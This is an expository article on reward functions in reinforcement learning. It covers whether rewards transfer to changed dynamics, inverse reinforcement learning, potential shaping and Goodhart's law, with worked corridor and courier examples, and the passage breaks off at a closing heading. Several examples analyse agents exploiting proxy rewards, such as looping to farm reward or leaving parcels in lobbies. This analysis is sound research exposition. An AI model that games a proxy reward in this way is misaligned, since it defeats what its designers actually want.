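# Whether reward functions carry over to changed environments, and goal-conditioned learning as an alternative

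## Rewards, values, and the argument against them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number for the result. The rule that sets the number is the reward function, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns large numbers over time. Researchers have used the method on backgammon, Go and Atari video games, among other problems. The rules of a board game stay fixed, but warehouses, roads and households change. A designer who wrote a reward function for one environment then has to worry about whether it still reflects what they want and how long the agent will need to adapt. Some researchers blame reward itself and would instead build agents that aim at goals, meaning states of affairs that the agent either reaches or fails to reach, with no running score.

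### States, policies and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state holds all the information that bears on the next reward and the next state, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) spell out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. A van's position on the map is enough if nothing else affects the next reward or state, but if the van can run out of fuel, the state must also include the fuel level.

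A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for each state and action (in some versions, for each state alone). The agent does not weigh all these numbers equally. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the total is the discounted return:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The value of a state is the discounted return that the agent can expect from there on. It depends on the policy, since a good state is worth little to an agent that behaves badly in it. Write V(s) for the value under the best possible policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

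V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action there, plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possibilities.

V appears on both sides, so the equation does not give its value directly. One standard method starts with a guess for every state, such as zero, and uses the right-hand side to compute a better estimate. Recomputing one state's value this way is called a Bellman update, and updating every state once is called a sweep. With enough sweeps, the estimates converge to V. Methods of this kind are called dynamic programming. Abel and colleagues recall two classical results that make the MDP convenient. It always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never needs to choose actions at random, and dynamic programming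 can find it. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Flemming's *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (2024) supplies proofs that the book leaves out.

### A corridor with two exits

In a small numerical example of these terms, eleven cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. Cells 0 and 10 are exits, and entering either one ends the episode. From any other cell, the agent moves one cell left or right, and the move always succeeds. Entering the left exit gives a reward of 4, entering the right exit gives 2, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

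Suppose the agent stands in cell 5. The left exit is five steps away. The first four steps pay nothing and the fifth pays 4, which by then has lost a tenth of its worth four times over, so going left is worth 4 × 0.9⁴ = 2.62. The right exit is just as far and pays half as much: 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.31. The same sum for each starting cell gives:

| Starting cell | Walking to the left exit | Walking to the right exit | Better direction |
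|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.86 | left |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.96 | left |
| 3 | 3.24 | 1.06 | left |
| 4 | 2.92 | 1.18 | left |
| 5 | 2.62 | 1.31 | left |
| 6 | 2.36 | 1.46 | left |
| 7 | 2.13 | 1.62 | left |
| 8 | 1.91 | 1.80 | left |
| 9 | 1.72 | 2.00 | right |

The larger number in each row is the optimal value of that cell. The optimal policy is to go left from every cell except cell 9. At this discount, a reward loses half its value after between six and seven steps of delay, so the richer exit is the better choice as long as it is no more than six steps farther away than the other exit. From cell 8 it is exactly six steps farther, so going left is only slightly better.

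The Bellman equation gives the same answer from local information only. Neither step from cell 5 gives an immediate reward, so the value of stepping left to cell 4 is 0.9 × 2.916 = 2.62, and the value of stepping right to cell 6 is 0.9 × 2.362 = 2.13. The 2.13 is higher than the 1.31 in the table because the table's figure is for walking right all the way, while the Bellman figure is for acting optimally after the first step, which in cell 6 means turning round.

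### Why a reward function is a proxy

In the corridor, the 4 and the 2 are part of the puzzle, but in practice somebody chooses the numbers to stand for something else. They are then subject to Goodhart's law, the observation associated with the economist Charles Goodhart that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: we care about education and measure test scores, or care about health and count steps. In another example, a university department measures research success by the number of publications. Chasing the number improves the research at first. But time is limited, and the department is soon flooding journals with variations of the same paper, so the count goes up while the research gets worse.

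A reward function is a proxy in the same sense. The true reward would express everything the designer wants. Designers usually can't write it down, because it is too complicated or depends on things that no sensor detects, so they train the agent on a simpler reward. Neth distinguishes several ways in which the simpler reward can fall short. It can leave out features that matter, weigh the right features wrongly, or track something that the designer does not care about but believes goes along with what they do care about. A cleaning robot rewarded for the weight of dust in its bag has a proxy of this last kind.

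How much harm a proxy does depends on the starting point. Neth shows this with a model of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, whose true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. An optimiser that can only measure happiness will put everything into it and end at x ≈ 4.25, y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a clear loss if it started at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but a small gain if it started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4.

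The world stays the same in both the department and the two-goods model. The damage arises because the harder the optimiser pushes on the measure, the more it gives up elsewhere. The argument against reward functions concerns a different problem, in which a proxy works well enough in the environment where the designer tried it but is then used in another. The two problems can combine, since a strong optimiser may find a gap that the change has opened between the proxy and what the designer wants. But a proxy can hold up under heavy optimisation in one environment and still fail in the next, so it matters what exactly has changed.

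### Three kinds of change

An environment can change in several ways, and a claim about rewards may hold for one kind of change but not another. For example, a courier firm might want customers to get their parcels, and pay its drivers for every parcel they scan at a customer's address.

A payoff change alters what earns reward but leaves the dynamics alone. For example, the firm might start to pay double for deliveries to hospitals. The streets and the effects of steering stay the same, and only the values of the destinations change. In the corridor example, a payoff change alters the rewards at the exits.

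In a dynamics change, actions lead to different outcomes but the designer's aim stays the same. For example, a bridge closes, and the road to the eastern suburbs now ends at a barrier. The firm still wants the parcels delivered and still pays per scan. In the corridor, an equivalent change would be a slippery floor, where a step to the left sometimes moves the agent to the right.

A feature change is less obvious. New kinds of states appear, or features that used to occur together no longer do, and again the aim stays the same. On all the firm's old routes, a scan at the address meant that the customer had the parcel. If the firm takes on a district of tower blocks with shared lobbies, a driver can scan the parcel in the lobby, leave it on the floor and collect the fee. In the corridor, the designer might have put the 4 on the left exit because the robot's charging station was there. In the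 next building the station is on the right, but the 4 is still on the left.

After a payoff change, the old reward function is out of date by definition, and the open question is how quickly the agent can act on the new one. With a closed bridge or a new lobby, the first question is whether the old reward function still favours the behaviour the designer wants, and the second is how quickly the agent can adapt.

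### The argument in three premises

The case against reward as a foundation has this form:

1. A reward function belongs to the environment for which its designer made it. When the environment changes, it stops tracking the aim.
2. The agent's values come from the reward function and the dynamics together. After a change the agent has to recompute them by Bellman updates, and this is slow.
3. Agents that pursue goals need no reward function, and so avoid both problems.

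Therefore reward is the wrong foundation for an agent in a changing world.

The main proponent is the computer scientist Thomas Ringstrom. In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) described, as a proof of principle, a "self-preserving agent" that has neither a reward signal nor reward maximisation as its objective. The agent has a simple physiology and can enter an irreversible state, equivalent to death, unless it plans and carries out policies that reach goals such as food or water. It selects among goals by empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much influence its actions have over what it will later observe. A summary of a more recent talk by Ringstrom, Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), gives the example of a traveller who panics after losing a passport. Ringstrom attributes the panic to a collapse in empowerment rather than a negative reward, because the trips,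 the events and the journey home have all become unreachable at once.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, make the fullest case. Their running example is a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend on the far side of a mountain range. The badger needs a key for the door in the mountain pass and must drink at a lake along the way or die of thirst. A reward function for this world would have to assign a number to every combination of position, thirst and items in hand. Ringstrom and Schrater object that such functions are hard to define when there are many variables, and that they link the agent's representations to "a fixed normative quantity", a standard of better and worse that stays the same when new goals and dangers appear. This is a somewhat more abstract form of the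 first premise above.

On the second premise, Ringstrom and Schrater write that value functions over such combined states are "brittle if the reward or world-model changes". The world-model is the agent's representation of the dynamics, so the complaint covers changes in both payoffs and dynamics. Slowness is a somewhat different problem and comes from the number of states. They hold that dynamic programming over the combined states is impractical once there are many variables. In the corridor, for example, the agent can stand in nine cells. If it also has ten levels of thirst and three items that it may or may not carry, every sweep must cover 9 × 10 × 8 = 720 states, and each further item doubles the number.

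They also object that values discard information, which helps explain why an agent would have to recompute so much. In the 2025 talk, according to Sensorimotor AI, Ringstrom called value functions "scorecards" that reduce a rich prediction about space and time to one number. For example, the value of 2.62 in cell 5 represents a reward of 4 on the fifth step, but an immediate reward of 2.62 would give the same value. The number alone does not record which exit the agent is heading for or when it will arrive. If an exit closes, an agent that has only the list of values cannot tell which of them depended on that exit.

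As for the third premise, Ringstrom and Schrater replace the reward function with a goal and a set of constraints. Their agent maximises feasibility, the probability of reaching the goal without first violating a constraint. It does this using a new kind of Bellman equation that also records where and when success or failure will occur. They claim that after a change, an agent can reuse most of these records and recompute only the parts affected. On his website, Ringstrom presents abandoning reward maximisation as an advantage for long-range planning and for explaining how an agent comes to have its own goals.

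The third premise also covers goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a larger body of work that has little to do with Ringstrom's equations. In this approach, the policy receives a goal as an extra input and usually learns from experience how to reach it, whereas Ringstrom's agents plan with a model of the dynamics that they already have. In the discussion after the 2025 talk, Ringstrom acknowledged that the two approaches are related, but claimed that his has an advantage in predicting when things happen and in combining old skills for new tasks. Evidence for one approach does not automatically support the other.

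### From reward to expected utility, and the opposing view

Some readers also interpreted the 2022 paper more ambitiously. Within weeks or months of such claims reaching the AI safety community, people there tend to connect them to the long-standing idea that expected utility maximisation is the "limit" of agency, the form that agents approach as they become more capable.

An expected utility maximiser assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the usual argument for expecting advanced AI systems to behave this way, which is that anyone who decides differently is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. A post on an alignment research forum presented Ringstrom's agent as a demonstration that the idea is wrong. The post relied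 on the contrast between a value function, which accumulates a quantity over time, and Ringstrom's agent, which represents things like money or energy as states with their own rules, such as a video game purse that holds at most 999 coins.

Readers of the post replied that reward and utility are different concepts. Rewards are numbers received at each step and added up, whereas a utility function ranks whole outcomes and need not be a sum. An agent could therefore maximise expected utility without using rewards. Because the three premises concern only reward, they are not enough to support the post's conclusion.

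The opposing view is the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever we mean by a goal or a purpose can be described well as maximising the expected sum of a single incoming number, the reward. Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, according to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to establish its exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Ringstrom and Schrater call the hypothesis a barrier to progress on problems of a certain size. Their example is the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, where what the player should do depends on the time, on what has happened so far and on many other variables. They reason that if the hypothesis is right, a reward-maximising Bellman equation ought to yield solutions to such a game, given an ideal model of its logic, but they know of no way to break the value function into parts small enough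 to compute.

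## When a reward function transfers to new dynamics

The first premise of the argument against reward is that a reward function stops tracking the designer's aim when the environment changes. For a dynamics change, such as the closed bridge, researchers can put a number on the damage. Call the true reward R and the reward that the agent actually uses R̂. Put the agent in an environment with new dynamics P′ and let it train on R̂ until it has the best policy for R̂ there. Then score that policy by the true reward and compare it with the best that any policy could have done:

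transfer loss = J(π_R) − J(π_R̂)

Here π_R and π_R̂ are the optimal policies under P′ for the true and learned rewards, and J is the expected discounted return under P′, measured in the true reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if this loss is at most ε in every one of them, and exactly transferable if the loss is always zero. The definition lets the agent retrain for as long as it needs, so it does not address the second premise, which is about speed.

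### The true reward always transfers

If R̂ is the true reward, the two policies achieve the same return and the loss is zero, whatever the new dynamics. This refutes the first premise in its general form. Suppose the corridor's only reward is 2, for entering the right exit, and someone then wires the motors backwards, so that the command "right" moves the robot left. The best policy changes completely, but the reward can stay the same because the designer still wants the robot to enter the right exit.

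But the reward has to refer to outcomes. In the original corridor, "2 for entering the right exit" and "2 for giving the command 'right' in cell 9" are equivalent. With the wires swapped, the second version rewards the robot for stepping back from cell 9 to cell 8. The robot can return to cell 9 and do it again, earning 2 on every other step for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.5, so it never leaves the corridor.

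The objection also assumes that the designer has the true reward. A hand-written reward may mix means with ends, and an agent can learn the wrong aim even from a correct reward. Still, if the true reward always transfers, then a reward's failure to transfer must come from how that particular R̂ differs from R, not from rewards in general. The theory is most developed for rewards inferred from behaviour in a single environment.

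Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations by an expert, such as a human driver, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, IRL is motivated by the idea that a reward summarises a task more concisely than a policy does and carries over better to new settings. A policy copied from one car in one city may be useless elsewhere, but the driver's reward could in principle be used to train a different car in a different city.

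### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration at all. A less obvious family of candidates comes from shaping, the practice of adding reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential at each step:

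R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the extra terms cancel except for the first and last. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Each later step cancels a term from the previous one in the same way. If the exits have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't influence that because it has already started in s₀. Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

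Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy, whichever Φ the designer picks. They also proved a converse, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) recount in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that no other class of additions to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves it.) This invariance is useful to a designer who wants to speed up training, but it is a problem for anyone inferring a reward from behaviour, since an optimal expert would act the same way under the original reward R and the shaped reward R′.

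In the corridor, let Φ be the optimal value of each cell, which is 1.181 in cell 4, 1.312 in cell 5 and 1.458 in cell 6. The shaped reward for stepping right from cell 5 is 0.9 × 1.458 − 1.312 = 0, and for stepping left it is 0.9 × 1.181 − 1.312 = −0.25. These are the advantages of the two actions. An action's advantage is what the agent gains or loses by taking it once and behaving optimally afterwards, compared with behaving optimally throughout.

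| Cell | Optimal value | Learned reward for "right" | Learned reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.38 |

An agent that trains on these numbers walks right from every cell, as it would with the true reward. From cell 5, the return is 0 for walking right and −1.31 for walking left all the way, compared with 1.31 and 0 under the true reward.

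Learning algorithms do arrive at this reward. In adversarial IRL, one neural network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. Fu and colleagues showed that in the simplest version, the learned reward converges to the advantage. They call such a reward "entangled" because the reward for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do in the training environment.

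When the motors are swapped, the command "right" moves the agent left. The learned reward for "right" is 0 in every cell, the highest value in the table, so the agent keeps giving that command and leaves by the exit that gives no reward. Its true return from cell 5 is 0. An agent trained on the true reward would have learned to give the command "left", for a return of 1.31, so the transfer loss is 1.31, the largest possible from that cell.

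The shaping causes this failure only because the table has one entry per cell and command and doesn't record where the robot ended up. If the learned reward kept the full form R′(s, a, s′), the agent would still act correctly after the swap. The command "right" in cell 5 would now lead to cell 4 and earn −0.25, so the agent would press "left". Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards that differ only by potential shaping in this full form and by positive scaling rank all policies in the same order under any dynamics.

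An expert who never errs reveals only which action is better in each state. Much of the theory therefore assumes a slightly random expert, who receives a small bonus for keeping their choices varied (this is called entropy regularisation, and the weight of the bonus is the temperature). This expert picks better actions more often, and the difference in frequency shows how much better they are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that even these demonstrations identify the reward only up to potential shaping. In the corridor, a reward table by cell and command has 18 entries. The expert's behaviour determines nine quantities, one comparison between "left" and "right" per cell, and leaves nine free, one potential per cell.

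### How bad the ambiguity can get

Skalse and Abate studied how the remaining ambiguity matters when the dynamics change, allowing rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and the action. Under all the standard models of expert behaviour, including the perfectly optimal expert and the slightly random one, a reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the old environment may have the wrong optimal policy in the new one. They also measured how far apart the candidate rewards can be, using a distance that compares how two rewards rank policies and has a maximum of 1. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour are at distance 1.

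This is surprising, since one would expect a small change in the dynamics to do little harm. Their example is a robot on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, and the command "right" moves the robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other commands scatter in the same way. These two example rewards fit their description. The first gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. The second gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each of the two right-hand diagonals, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor both average 1 for the command "right", since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and both average −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down", so an expert would act the same under either. On a dry floor, where "right" always means straight right, an expert would go right under the first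 reward and left under the second.

Defining a learned reward on outcomes isn't enough to make it transfer, because both rewards here are defined that way. On the slippery floor, the robot could never choose a straight move over a diagonal one, so its behaviour could not show which the expert valued.

Skalse and Abate found the same problem when only the discount changes. For example, an agent might be able to go from a start state to a finish either directly or through a midpoint. Suppose the reward for reaching the midpoint is raised by 90 and the reward for going on to the finish is lowered by 100. At a discount of 0.9 the two changes cancel, because the 100 comes one step later and counts as 90. At a discount of 0.8 it counts as only 80, so the detour becomes more attractive by 10. If the true rewards are around 1 or 2, this spurious 10 determines which route the agent takes.

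These worst cases rule out a guarantee but don't show that failure is typical. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple, and the learning algorithm favours simple rewards, the learned reward may well be close to the true one. The size of the spurious terms also matters, since the 90 and the 100 in the last example had to be much larger than the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cap the size of the candidate rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms. With those changes, they show that a reward learned from one slightly random expert transfers approximately to nearby dynamics, with a bound on the loss that tightens as the new dynamics approach the old. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate rescale rewards before comparing them, so a tiny true reward plus a large shaping term still counts as completely wrong.

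### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues addressed this by making the learned reward independent of the action. They split the network into a part g(s), which receives only the state, and a shaping part γh(s′) − h(s). During training, the shaping part can represent the expert's value function, so g doesn't have to. Only g is used in the new environment. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the training dynamics meet one further condition, then a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant. It therefore gives the right policy under all dynamics.

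The further condition is that chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The corridor fails this condition because nothing links an even cell to an odd one. Cell 5 links cells 4 and 6, for example, and cell 6 links cells 5 and 7. A learned reward could therefore contain a chequerboard, with an extra 0.9 for arriving in any even cell and a penalty of 1 for arriving in any odd one, except at the exits. The robot has to alternate between odd and even cells, so the bonuses and penalties cancel after discounting, and the pattern would not show up in any demonstration. But a new robot that can also stand still would park in an even cell and collect 0.9 per step, worth 9 in all, instead of walking to the exit for 2. Fu and colleagues mention adding the option of staying put in every state as one way to satisfy the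 condition in training.

The experiments at least partly support the theory. The first used small environments with 16 states and random dynamics. The state-only version recovered the true reward, which led to an optimal policy under new dynamics. The version that could depend on actions instead learned a shaped advantage, and its policy under the new dynamics was only slightly better than acting at random. The second experiment used a maze where the path to the goal went around the left of a wall in training and around the right in the test. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the state-only reward. The action-dependent rewards, and a policy copied directly from the expert, kept sending it along the old path, which was now blocked.

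In the harder test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy trained to imitate the intact ant scored −58.8, so transferring the reward clearly worked better than transferring the policy. But the learned reward led to less than half the score of an ant trained on the true reward after the injury, which was 315.5.

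Restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, the state-only version scored 891.9 in its original environment, against 1839.8 for the version that could use actions. A state-only reward also can't express some things a designer may care about, such as the energy a movement uses.

A later paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeated the maze and disabled-ant tests and added an ant with legs twice as long. It compared two common training algorithms, PPO and SAC, both for learning the reward and for retraining on it. Even with the right restriction in place, how well a reward transferred depended on the algorithm used to learn it. Rewards learned with PPO transferred better than those learned with SAC, which still depended partly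 on the training dynamics.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

Another way to cut down the candidates is to watch experts with the same reward under different dynamics. Each environment leaves its own family of shaped rewards open, and a candidate has to belong to both families to survive. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Rolland and colleagues worked out in 2022 exactly when two slightly random experts are enough to fix the reward up to a constant. Write P⁰ and P¹ for the two dynamics as matrices, |S| for the number of states, and E for the matrix that copies each state's number to all the actions available there. The condition is

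rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

In words, the only addition to the reward that counts as shaping in both environments is a constant.

Suppose we watch two experts in the corridor, one with normal motors and one with swapped motors. The first expert alone leaves nine numbers free. Adding the second removes eight of them, including the advantage table that sent the robot the wrong way. The chequerboard remains because both robots still alternate between odd and even cells, so this pair of experts narrowly fails to meet the condition.

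Meeting the rank condition isn't enough either, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed with a counterexample that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The experts have almost no influence on where they end up, so they act almost at random and would do much the same if the reward were reversed. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the reversed reward still fits the first expert perfectly and the second with an error that shrinks as β does.

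A learner with perfect knowledge of both policies could still tell the two rewards apart, but one with a finite number of demonstrations may well settle on the reversed reward. In a third environment, the agent always goes from state 0 to state 1 and can then choose whether to stay. The true reward favours staying, while the reversed reward favours leaving. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the loss from optimising the reversed reward at about 4.81, where a reward of 1 on every step forever would be worth 10.

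Their own proposal is to replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments hide information about the reward. If each expert is optimal for the learned reward to within an error ε̂, the transfer loss under any dynamics is at most

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ/2)]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The wider the angle, the better the guarantee. In the counterexample the angle is tiny, and so the bound is useless, as it should be. For dynamics that differ substantially the bound is finite, but it may still be enormous. With the usual form of randomness, one factor in it is exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ the temperature. For γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1 this factor alone is e²⁰, nearly half a billion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and say that it remains open when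 they can be improved.

In practice the method did better than the constants suggest. In a gridworld experiment, it learned a reward from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The reward was then tested on a grid with a south wind and on a windless grid where each command did what another used to do, which is the swapped-motor problem with four directions. Transfer to both grids improved as the training winds grew stronger and the angle between the two training environments widened.

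### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations are hard to collect, while changing the friction in a simulator or moving some blocks on a table is often easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner pick the dynamics. In a warm-up phase, the learner watches the expert in each available environment. After that, it always picks the environment expected to give the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one of the environments.

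They prove that with n rounds of m demonstrations each, the worst transfer loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/(nm), at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. For environments outside the set, the loss has a second term for the aspects of the reward that can't be learned from any available environment, and more demonstrations don't reduce this term. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal with a known temperature, though a mistaken temperature adds only an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

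One test used generated sets of 100 mazes with random walls and three goals of different worth. The learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. It did this without the warm-up, which turned out to be an unnecessary precaution. Some of the mazes it tended to choose had no solution. An expert who can't reach any goal but has room to move will wander evenly, which shows that none of the cells within reach is worth more than the others.

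A separate experiment used sets of ten random environments, with 100 demonstrations in all, and then measured the worst loss over 1000 environments that the learner had never seen:

| Method | Loss (× 100), evenly varied training set | Loss (× 100), unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Learner picks the environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
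| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The bottom two rows cast some doubt on the founding idea of IRL. A reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than copying what the expert did there. A reward inferred from several environments transferred much better than copying when the training set was evenly varied. When it was not, a reward learned by taking the environments in turn barely beat copying, and most of the improvement came from choosing the environments well. These results are good evidence for the first premise if we narrow it to rewards inferred from one environment. However, the environments had a few dozen states at most, and the learner could compute everything exactly.

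### Planning when several rewards remain possible

Sometimes there is no second environment to observe. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods then pick an arbitrary reward from the set of candidates and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much loss this might cause. They suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the candidates.

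Suppose the candidates for the robot with swapped motors are the true reward and the advantage table. Always pressing "right" from cell 5 loses 1.31 if the true reward is correct and nothing if the table is correct. Always pressing "left" loses nothing if the true reward is correct and 1.25 if the table is. A robot that tosses a coin at the start and sticks with the result has an expected loss of at most 0.66. This is better than committing to the wrong candidate, but it is still half of what the robot could have earned. Lazzati and Metelli accept that their approach can't always help. If even the best policy has too large a worst-case loss, the only options are to collect more information or accept a weaker guarantee.

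### New combinations of known dynamics and goals

More recent work with neural networks lets the goal vary along with the dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains on demonstrations that cover several pairings of dynamics and goals, then tests on new pairings of the same dynamics and goals. For example, an agent that has seen an expert run slowly on a slippery surface and fast on a rough one might have to run fast on the slippery one. The system learns two representations of each state, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. The reward for a state is high when both representations resemble those of experts at the same stage of the task.

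On four simulated walking and swimming bodies, the system reached between 93 and 97 per cent of the expert's return on new pairings of goal and dynamics. The best rival methods reached about 90 per cent, and one designed for changed dynamics with a fixed goal reached between 50 and 57 per cent. When Gui and colleagues held the goal fixed and varied only the dynamics, that rival did just as well as their own system. Splitting the representation evidently helps with new pairings but adds little when only the dynamics change. In a simulation of a robot arm that feeds people, gives them drinks or scratches an itch while working around new obstacles, the system succeeded in 62 per cent of trials and the next best method in 31 per cent.

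These results depended on extra information. The environment had to label the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task, and in the standard set-up the system also received a fifth of the states from an expert's run in the target environment. On the half-cheetah, the system achieved 95 per cent of the expert's return with a fifth of the states, 53 per cent with a tenth and 27 per cent with a twentieth. With no expert states from the target, it achieved 4 per cent, and no rival method scored above 6 per cent. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any target data is outside the scope of their work.

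## Why a proxy fails when the environment changes

A reward inferred from behaviour can fail in a new environment because more than one reward fit the behaviour. A reward that a designer writes by hand can fail too, even though it is fully specified. It can fail because it is optimised too hard or because the environment changes, and these two causes are easy to confuse. The university department pushed too hard on its publication count in an unchanged environment. The courier firm's drivers tried no harder than before, but their new routes had unlocked lobbies where they could leave parcels. Pushing less hard would have helped the department but hardly the firm, because leaving a parcel in a lobby takes little ingenuity.

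### Return as a product of two lists

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the department's kind of failure with geometry. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is the dot product of η and the reward function, which is the sum of each entry of η times the reward for that state and action. In the corridor, an agent that walks left from cell 5 has an occupancy of 1 for stepping left in cell 5, 0.9 for stepping left in cell 4, and so on down to 0.656 in cell 1. The agent's only reward is the 4 for the last step, so the return is 0.656 × 4 = 2.62, as before.

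The occupancies an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function defines a direction in this space, and a policy at a corner farthest in that direction is optimal.

A triangle is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a courier has three options for each parcel, and the firm's fee rewards speed as well as delivery:

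| | Hand it over | Leave it in the lobby | Drive past |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The driver makes one decision per parcel, so the occupancies are the probabilities of the three options. The driver starts by choosing each option with probability one third, then shifts the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The average fee is 3. Handing over pays 1 more than that, the lobby pays 2 more and driving past pays 3 less, so the probabilities change in the proportions 1 : 2 : −3. When the probability of driving past reaches zero, the path reaches an edge of the triangle and has to turn. From there, the driver can raise the proxy only by replacing handovers with lobby drops.

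| Point on the path | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start: all three equally likely | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Edge: 4/9 handed over, 5/9 in the lobby | 4.56 | 3.89 |
| End: everything in the lobby | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true reward rises and then falls.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far apart two rewards are by the angle between their directions, after removing anything that does not affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every option. Here the angle is about 34 degrees. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the path must raise the true reward. Once the path reaches a face and turns, the true reward may fall. The path may turn many times in a larger problem, and the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each turn. More optimisation therefore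 makes a drop in the true reward more likely, and a proxy at a small angle to the true reward is safer.

### How often this happens, and the price of stopping early

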